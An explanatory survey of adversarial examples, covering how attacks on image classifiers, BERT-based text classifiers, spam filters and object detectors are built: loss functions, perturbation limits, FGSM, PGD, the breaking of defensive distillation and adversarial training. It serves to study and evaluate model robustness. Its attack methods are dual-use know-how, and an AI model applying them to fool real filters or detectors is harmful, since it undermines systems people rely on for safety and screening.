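# Generating adversarial examples for text, images and object detectors: objective functions, constraints and rule-based attacks

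## What an adversarial example is, and the parts of an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though a person would see that the correct answer has not changed. The attacker changes only the input, after training has ended and the model's parameters are fixed. Security researchers call this evasion, as distinct from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks and puts prompts written to make a chat model break its rules under a separate heading for generative AI.

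The best-known image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so the two images look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode", not "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

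*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a text example using a short film review, "Perfect performance by the actor". A classifier built on the language model BERT rated it positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" was changed to "Spotless", the same classifier rated it negative with 100% confidence. Anyone comparing the two versions would notice the change at once. "Spotless performance" is slightly odd English, but nobody would take it for a complaint, so the correct rating is still positive.

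### Three kinds of victim model

The model that an attack is meant to fool is the victim model. An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and computes one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, $Z(x)$ in the notation of Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one,

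$$f(x)_c = \frac{e^{Z(x)_c}}{\sum_k e^{Z(x)_k}},$$

and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. In a neural network every step from pixels to logits normally has a usable derivative. Someone who holds the parameters can therefore compute how each logit would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

A text classifier also computes logits, but it does so from embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that it looks up for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. This lookup makes attacks harder. Derivatives with respect to the embeddings exist, but a small change to the embedding of "perfect" generally gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

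An object detector locates objects as well as classifying them. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) uses a common design, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, in which a convolutional network turns the image into feature maps at several scales. At each location on those maps, the detector starts from several preset boxes, or anchors. One output branch gives class scores for each box, and another corrects the box's position and size. Some detectors also output an objectness score, the confidence that a box contains an object of any class. The detector then discards all boxes below a confidence threshold.

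The remaining boxes usually include several around the same object. Detectors measure the overlap between two boxes with intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 units of area and cover 120, which gives 0.67. The last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box, deletes others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes still left.

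A detector gives an attacker more to target than a classifier does. Lébé and colleagues list attacks that make real objects vanish, fabricate objects, change labels, or slow the detector down. Making an object vanish takes more than suppressing its highest-scoring box, because non-maximum suppression will then keep the next-highest one.

Average precision (AP) is the standard measure of a detector's accuracy. To compute it for one class, we rank all detections by confidence and count a detection as correct if its overlap with a real object not yet matched to another detection meets a threshold, often 0.5. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean AP over classes is mAP, and mAP@50 is mAP with an overlap threshold of 0.5.

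Suppose an image holds two objects, and the detector reports a correct box at confidence 0.9, a false one at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.7. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first object and 2/3 when it finds the second, so AP is about 0.83. An attack that erases the third box lowers AP to 0.5. An attack that keeps all three boxes and adds a false one at 0.95 also lowers it to 0.5. We can't tell from a fall in AP alone whether objects disappeared or false ones appeared, and the difference matters a good deal when a car relies on the detector to steer.

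### Goal, objective, constraint, search

Attacks on all three kinds of model fit one formula:

$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} \; L(f(x'), y)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct answer and $f$ the victim model. $L$ is the objective function, which rises as the victim's output moves towards the error the attacker wants. $C(x)$ is the constraint, the set of altered inputs the attacker may use. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses this form for attacks on classifiers, and Lébé and colleagues use it for attacks on detectors.

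The formula leaves out the goal and the search. The goal is a yes-or-no test of whether the attack has worked. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one chosen wrong answer $y^*$, so its objective function measures closeness to $y^*$. With only two classes, as in the film review, the two goals are the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, mention other tests, such as pushing the correct label out of the model's top few guesses.

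An attack can improve its objective a lot without reaching its goal. If an attack on a two-class model lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.51, the model still picks the correct answer, so the attack has failed.

The search is the procedure for finding a good $x'$. It may follow a gradient or try edits one by one. Some attacks replace it with a generator network trained in advance, or with a fixed rule such as "swap two neighbouring letters". Searches are rarely guaranteed to find the true maximum, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

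An attack can instead look for the smallest change that produces an error. Early work on deep networks did this, and Biggio and Roli think it led to the misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. The size of the smallest change is a good measure of how sensitive a model is, but they argue that a real attacker would make as large a change as the limit allows to get a confident error. They recommend raising the limit step by step and plotting how accuracy falls.

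Writing down $C(x)$ for an image takes one line:

$$C(x) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \,\}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change (the largest change to any one pixel, for instance), the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps it, and the second condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. An attacker can check whether an image meets these limits by subtracting the original from it, and can bring an image that exceeds them back within the limits with simple arithmetic. The norm is exact, though it only roughly approximates how people see the change.

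Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, since there is no word 1/255 of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because inserting a single "not" can reverse a review, while a paraphrase can alter nearly every word and keep the meaning. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) therefore builds the allowed set in two stages. A transformation generates candidate edits, then linguistic constraints remove those that damage meaning or fluency. The constraints catalogued by Morris and colleagues include limits on the distance between word embeddings, matching parts of speech, grammar checkers, and a minimum similarity between the two sentences according to a separate neural network. Whether an edit is allowed therefore often depends on another model, which also makes mistakes.

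The search also changes, because a 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has $11^{20}$ versions, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$, and the search can't move between them in small steps along a gradient.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches depends on access to the victim.

| Level of access | What the attacker can read | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
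| White-box | The victim's parameters and gradients | The exact gradient of the objective |
| Score-based | The victim's probabilities or logits for any input submitted | How the scores shift after each change |
| Decision-based ("hard-label" in text papers) | Only the victim's final answer | Whether the answer flips |
| Transfer | A surrogate model that the attacker holds | The surrogate's gradient, in the hope that the result also fools the victim |

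The last three are all black-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues argue that decision-based attacks deserve the most attention in practice, since deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. They add that these attacks are harder to block by hiding the gradient, because they don't use it. A defender can stop many white-box attacks by inserting a step with no usable derivative, but the model's underlying weakness remains. Brendel and colleagues blame this for several premature claims of robustness.

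The term "black-box" can also understate how much any attacker knows. Biggio and Roli point out that someone attacking an animal classifier already knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on animal pictures. White-box tests are still useful as the worst case.

Researchers call these assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. This seems right, because any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the panda image with a photograph of a gibbon.

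### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack fools the victim model. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the number of all adversarial examples. This definition doesn't specify how to count inputs that the model got wrong before the attack.

An attack's success rate can vary a lot depending on which examples are counted. Morris and colleagues trained a small classifier on film reviews and ran several attacks on it. Per 1,000 reviews, it classified 773 correctly before any attack and 590 under an attack that introduces typing errors. Assuming the attack corrected none of the original mistakes, it made 183 correct answers wrong. The success rate is therefore 24% of the 773 reviews the model first got right, or 18% of all 1,000. Counting every wrong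 answer as a success, including the 227 that were wrong before the attack, gives 41%.

The last of these problems nearly disappears for a strong attack. TextFooler, the synonym-swapping method behind the "spotless" example, left the same classifier with about 22 correct answers. It therefore succeeded on 97% of the reviews the model had originally classified correctly, or 98% if the original errors are counted as successes. The inflation is worst for weak attacks on inaccurate models. The 24% figure is the most informative of the three because it counts only errors the attack caused.

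Even a well-defined success rate applies only to the threat model it was measured under. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, warns against comparing rates across different attacker capabilities or goals. For example, a 60% success rate for a targeted attack with 1,000 possible labels may well be harder to achieve than a 90% rate for an untargeted one.

### From spam filters to detectors

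Spam filters were among the first targets. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for every change to a message. The filter was naive Bayes, which in effect gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The spammer's best reply is the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the sum below the filter's threshold, and the paper gives an algorithm for finding it. The spammer's edits were also limited because the email still had to be clear enough to sell the product.

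In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* tested a simpler attack, which leaves the spam as it is and adds words typical of legitimate mail. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam did far better, and adding fewer than 150 from a well-chosen list got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. When the attacker could send test messages, 30 words were enough. This second method needed only the filter's verdict on each message, so it would now be called a decision-based attack. It first changed a message word by word until the verdict flipped, which produced a message that was just barely classified as spam. It then added dictionary words to that message one at a time to see which ones made the filter classify it as legitimate.

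Those filters were linear, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past one such model. The rate turned out to be low because the attack was weak. Biggio, Roli and their co-authors used the gradient of the classifier's output to evade nonlinear models, including neural networks. They also showed that attacks computed on a surrogate model worked against the target model.

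Deep learning researchers later made the same discovery while studying a different question. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and expected that changing a label would take visible changes to the object or its background. Instead, almost invisible changes were enough. The team could also choose which wrong label the network gave, and made it label pictures of quite different things "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different architecture or different training data.

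Attacks on text followed within a few years. HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose word or character swaps, appeared in 2017, and by 2020 Morris and colleagues had collected 16 published text attacks in one software library. Work on object detectors began in the same period. The 2019 review by Wiyatno and colleagues already covers ShapeShifter, which fools a detector with altered stop signs. In 2026, Lébé and colleagues still describe detection as less studied than classification.

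## Objective functions for fooling image classifiers

A gradient-based attack needs an objective function that changes gradually as the image changes. Misclassification itself is unsuitable because it is either true or false, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attack instead optimizes a smooth substitute, and a poor substitute can make it fail on a model that is easy to fool.

### Smallest change or largest loss

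Szegedy and colleagues looked for the closest image that a network would assign to a chosen label $t$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

The condition on the label gives the search no direction to follow, so they replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

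The loss falls as the network becomes more confident of $t$, and $c$ sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. They solved this with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within the valid range. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They repeated the search for different values of $c$, since the smallest change comes from the largest $c$ that still produces label $t$. In the paper, they look for the smallest $c$, but this seems to be a slip because $c$ multiplies the distance. This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so it gives an approximation.

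The approximation was good enough to bring the accuracy of two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, down to zero with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the method took too much computation to run inside a training loop.

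The alternative is to maximize the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, as Croce and Hein (2020) do in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss in small steps and moves the image back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside.

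An attacker can turn a fixed-budget attack into a smallest-change attack by repeating it with smaller and smaller budgets. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this in *AttackBench*, which compared 102 attack implementations with a cap of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A score of 100% means that an attack always matched the smallest change found by any attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the fixed-budget attack APGD scored 92.9% for changes measured by Euclidean distance, the same as DDN, an attack designed to find small changes. The choice between the two forms therefore seems to matter less than the loss and the search.

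### Cross-entropy

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which made it the obvious first choice for attacks. For a class $y$ with logit $z_y$ and probability $p_y$ it is

$$\text{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

An untargeted attack raises this number for the correct class. A targeted attack lowers it for the target class.

A classifier can have a high cross-entropy loss and still be right. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model must be right. A loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so the model must be wrong. Between those values, it may be either. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of one image. In the first, the correct class had 30% of the probability and its nearest rival 20%, so the attack failed with a loss of 1.196.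 In the second, the correct class had 35% and a rival had 57%, so the attack succeeded with a loss of only 1.057. In the failed attack, PGD had spread the probability over many wrong classes instead of concentrating it on one. Liu and colleagues estimate that this happens on 1.5% to 3% of images.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports a far larger mismatch between loss and accuracy. Under attack, two models' average losses differed by 0.052, while their accuracies differed by almost 60 percentage points. The losses and accuracies can't describe the same attacked images, because one model's accuracy was only 8.35%, which implies an average loss of at least 0.63, and the reported averages are around 0.4.

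### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the smallest-change form but replaced the loss. Their Euclidean version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $c$ multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so a larger $c$ allows a larger change. The difference inside the outer maximum is the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit, which is negative exactly when the model predicts $t$. Once the target's logit leads by $\kappa$, the loss stops falling and further optimization only reduces the distance. Setting $\kappa$ to 0 gives the smallest changes. A larger $\kappa$ makes the model more confident in its error, and Carlini and Wagner used these examples to fool a second model that they had not attacked directly.

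To keep pixels valid, they wrote each one as

$$x_i+\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

and searched over $w$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels after each step would also work, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

They chose $c$ by 20 rounds of binary search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each round. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. They then rounded the pixels to the 256 levels of a real image file. If rounding made the attack fail, they changed one pixel at a time until it worked again.

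Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on MNIST with random target classes. With the tanh form, attacks using the logit margin always succeeded, with an average Euclidean change of 3.47. Attacks using the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average change of 4.35, about 25% more than with the logit margin.

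Their explanation is clearest for another of the seven functions, $\max(0.5-p_t,\,0)$, which succeeded 55% of the time. Near the original image, $p_t$ barely changes when the image does, so $c$ has to be enormous to start the search, and it averaged about $10^6$ in their runs. As the image moves away from the original, the gradient grows exponentially, and the term multiplied by $c$ then far outweighs the distance term.

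The untargeted margin loss is $-z_y+\max_{i\neq y} z_i$, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. It also works as the loss in a fixed-budget attack.

### How a gradient vanishes

Suppose a three-class model gives an image the logits (12, 2, 1), and the first class is correct. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.999938, 0.000045 and 0.000017. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels as

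$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

so the weight on the first logit's gradient is $p_y-1$, or about −0.00006. The weights on the other two are their own tiny probabilities. For the untargeted margin loss, the three weights are −1, 1 and 0. The pull on the first logit is about 16,000 times stronger.

A small gradient doesn't necessarily stop an attack, since many attacks use only its sign and move each pixel by a fixed amount. Rounding is a bigger problem because it can make the gradient exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by 100, to get (1200, 200, 100), doesn't change the model's decisions on any image, but it reduces the second probability to about $10^{-434}$. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0, and every term of the cross-entropy gradient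 becomes zero. PGD then stays where it started, and the experimenter records that the model withstood the attack. If this happens across the test set, an undefended model looks almost perfectly robust. The margin loss avoids this problem because its weights are still −1, 1 and 0.

Targeted cross-entropy is less likely to lose its gradient, because its derivative with respect to the target's logit is $p_t-1$, which is close to −1 at the start of the attack. But code that computes the probabilities before taking the logarithm can still lose this gradient, because it rounds $p_t$ to zero first.

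Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which can't change any decision, made the attack far more effective.

A very large perturbation budget can expose a flaw in an attack. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a cross-entropy attack with a budget of 255/255, enough to replace the image with any other. Even after extensive tuning, the attack failed to fool one model on some images. Since the budget allowed any change, the failure had to lie in the attack, so the researchers switched to a margin loss.

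### The defeat of defensive distillation

The best-known case of this mistake is defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it as protection against adversarial examples. The defender trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature $T$, such as 100. The defender then trains a second network of the same size, also at temperature $T$, using the first network's output probabilities as labels, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using the second network.

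Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation reduced attack success on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. They attributed the drop to gradients shrinking by a factor of $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack.

Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They modified a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

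Their longer paper explains why this worked. During training, the network learns to produce logits large enough to give confident answers even after division by $T$. When the defender removes the division, the logits entering the softmax are about $T$ times too large. At a temperature of 100, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. With cross-entropy, the gradients rounded to zero, as in the example with (1200, 200, 100), and L-BFGS stalled. It worked again with the margin loss or with the logits divided by $T$.

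The new attack succeeded on 100% of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 under each of three norms. Distillation raised the average Euclidean change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but this is far less protection than first reported. Rounding may not fully explain why earlier attacks failed, because the fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

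Researchers use the term gradient masking for the general problem in which a model loses its useful gradients but still has adversarial examples. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) uses the term, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence, and proposes a revised one.

### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein designed a loss that a change of scale can't affect, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

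$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit, so the denominator is the gap between the largest and the third largest. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels don't change. For example, the loss is −10/11 for logits (12, 2, 1) and −1000/1100, which is equal, for (1200, 200, 100). Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. Multiplying the logits by 100 would change the plain margin from −10 to −1,000, and Croce and Hein note that a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

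The denominator uses the third-largest logit because dividing by the gap between the largest and second-largest would give −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero. The ratio therefore needs at least three classes. The targeted version divides $z_t-z_y$ by the gap between the largest logit and the average of the third and fourth largest, so it needs at least four classes.

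Croce and Hein ran APGD, their version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with each loss on 43 models trained to resist attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The margin loss was close to DLR on average but had worse failures on individual models. For models trained to resist attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change, the choice of loss made little difference.

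Another remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits first. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier method that divides the logits by the gap between the top two. In the worked example, this turns (12, 2, 1) into (1.2, 0.2, 0.1) and changes the weight on the first logit from −0.00006 to about −0.41. Because rounding can distort a gradient well before the gradient reaches zero, the paper's own loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates the scale at every step to keep the rounding error small relative to the gradient.

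### Losses on internal features

An attack can also aim at a layer inside the network. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, a simple untargeted loss is

$$L(x') = \|\phi_l(x')-\phi_l(x)\|_2^2,$$

which the attacker maximises within the budget. A targeted version minimises the distance to the features of an image from another class.

Feature losses are mainly useful in transfer attacks. The surrogate model's final layer reflects its own classes and training, while its earlier layers may respond to shapes and textures that other models also use. Guo and colleagues say in their survey that attacks on internal representations often transfer better. A feature loss also suits an attacker who has a copy of a shared image encoder but not the classifier built on it.

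Internal features can also strengthen white-box attacks. Yu and colleagues cite LAFEAT, which does this without combining several methods. An attack that uses only a feature loss can fail, because a large shift in one layer doesn't necessarily change the final label. The attacker also has to choose the layer.

### Comparisons under equal compute

Yu and colleagues tested each loss in a 100-step attack with the same step sizes and momentum. For four of their 30 models, the table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column gives the results for AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that uses at least 4,900 steps.

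| Defence and dataset | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 63.18 | 60.51 | 60.60 | 60.09 | 60.04 |
| YOPO, CIFAR-10 | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| TRADES, MNIST | 93.69 | 93.88 | 94.49 | 93.62 | 92.71 |

The first row repeats the distillation result on a newer defence, with cross-entropy making the model look almost twice as robust as it is. Gaps this large are rare. The margin loss beats cross-entropy by one to three percentage points on most of the CIFAR-10 models and does slightly worse on all five MNIST models. T-MIFPE beats the margin loss on every model except the one in the first row, where it loses by 0.05 points.

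The ranking can also change with the norm. Liu and colleagues ran PGD with cross-entropy and an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's for 500 steps each against a defended CIFAR-10 model. With a limit on the largest pixel change, PGD succeeded on 48.47% of images and the Carlini and Wagner attack on 53.70%. With a limit on Euclidean distance, PGD's success rate rose to 60.42% and the Carlini and Wagner attack's fell to 48.60%.

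Liu and colleagues' own attack, SDM, did better than both, with 54.43% and 68.02%. It first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers those of the competing classes one after another so that a single wrong class can become the most probable. This addresses the spreading problem directly, but the number of stages and the number of steps in each need tuning.

Isolating the effect of the loss is harder when comparing published software. On ImageNet, with a limit on the largest pixel change, Cinà and colleagues found that the original code for APGD scored 39.1% on their scale, while another library's version scored 97%. A plausible cause is that the original used cross-entropy and the other used DLR by default. But both versions were among the best attacks on CIFAR-10, and nobody tested them with only the loss swapped.

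There may be better losses than cross-entropy, margin and DLR. In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran APGD for 50 steps with each of eight losses on 17 defended models. On every model, the most successful single loss was one of four that earlier researchers had found by automated search. One of these is $\sum_i \exp(10\,p_i/\max_j p_j)$, which rises as the other classes' $p_i$ approach the largest. *MOS-Attack* also introduces two attacks that each optimise three losses together on a single altered image. On one large CIFAR-10 model, the attack with cross-entropy, margin and DLR caused 31.19% of images to be misclassified, slightly fewer than cross-entropy alone at 31.43%. The attack with three of the searched losses reached 33.51%.

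## Limits on image changes, and gradient search within them

An attacker who could redraw the whole image would have no trouble raising any of these losses, so the limit on the change matters as much as the loss. Most image research measures the change $\delta = x'-x$ with one of three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

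The $L_0$ norm counts how many values change, regardless of how much each one changes. An attack under this limit leaves most of the photograph unchanged and turns a few scattered pixels into bright or dark specks. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack that changes a single pixel.

The $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. Under an $L_2$ limit, the attacker can spread the change thinly or concentrate it, and the result often looks like faint smudges where the model is most sensitive. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each value. Changing every value by the same amount gives the same $L_\infty$ norm as changing only one, so attacks usually change nearly all of them, which looks like faint grain over the whole picture.

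A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the usual test budgets are 8/255 in $L_\infty$ or 0.5 in $L_2$. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget. But the $L_2$ budget allows an attacker to change a single value by half its full range, which the $L_\infty$ budget forbids. A model that withstands one kind of change may therefore fail on the other.

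### The fast gradient sign method

Close to the original image, a smooth loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$$

Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the attacker can set each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The product $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size $\varepsilon$. The best single step is therefore

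$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),$$

which raises the linearised loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to make the panda example. It needs only one gradient. Under an $L_2$ limit, the same reasoning gives $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, a variant that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the Fast Gradient $L_2$ method.

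The step works by adding up many tiny effects. Take a linear model that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results. If the average absolute weight is $m$, the sign step moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.001$ the score moves by about 4.7. In a two-class logistic model, that can lower the probability of the correct class from 98% to 30%. If the weights are all the same size, random noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255 typically shifts the score by only about 0.012, because most of the effects cancel.

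For a linear model, the sign step is exactly the worst change the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unmodified digits and 99% of digits changed by an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are built from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that are linear within each of many small regions. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation, but the result rules out only the strict version of the explanation, since a function can bend many times and still rise steadily overall.

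The approximation gets worse with distance from the original image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Making the budget sixteen times as large barely increased the error rate, probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide further out.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

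PGD gets around this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image back within the limits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the budget.

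On the 0–255 scale, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8 and $\alpha$ is 2. An original value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 107 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. An original value of 252 could reach 260 within the budget, so the attack also clips it to 255. Clipping moves a value back towards the original, so it can't make the change exceed the budget. Under an $L_2$ limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole change to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.

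Each of these choices can go wrong:

- **Starting point.** If the attack starts at the original image and the gradient there is zero or misleading, it may never get going. A random start usually avoids this, but makes the result partly a matter of luck.
- **Step size.** With very small steps, the attack runs out of iterations before it has used its budget. With very large ones, values jump back and forth between the edges of their range.
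- **Projection.** The attack has to measure the change from the original image. If it measures from the previous step, the total change can grow past the budget.
- **Clipping.** Without it, the attack may succeed only with pixel values that no image file can hold. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping as an optional setting for FGSM.
- **Restarts.** Repeating the attack from new random points catches images that one run missed, but it doesn't help if the gradient is zero everywhere.

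Mądry and colleagues' results on MNIST show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack's settings. Their defended network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. Forty such steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, which is not enough to cross the 0.6-wide range that the budget allows. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

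They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

### Adversarial training

If PGD finds nearly the worst allowed change, a defender can use it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

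$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network's parameters $\theta$. For each batch of images, the defender runs PGD against the current network and then updates $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst-case image for the outer problem. Its conditions don't strictly hold here, because networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the training loss still fell steadily.

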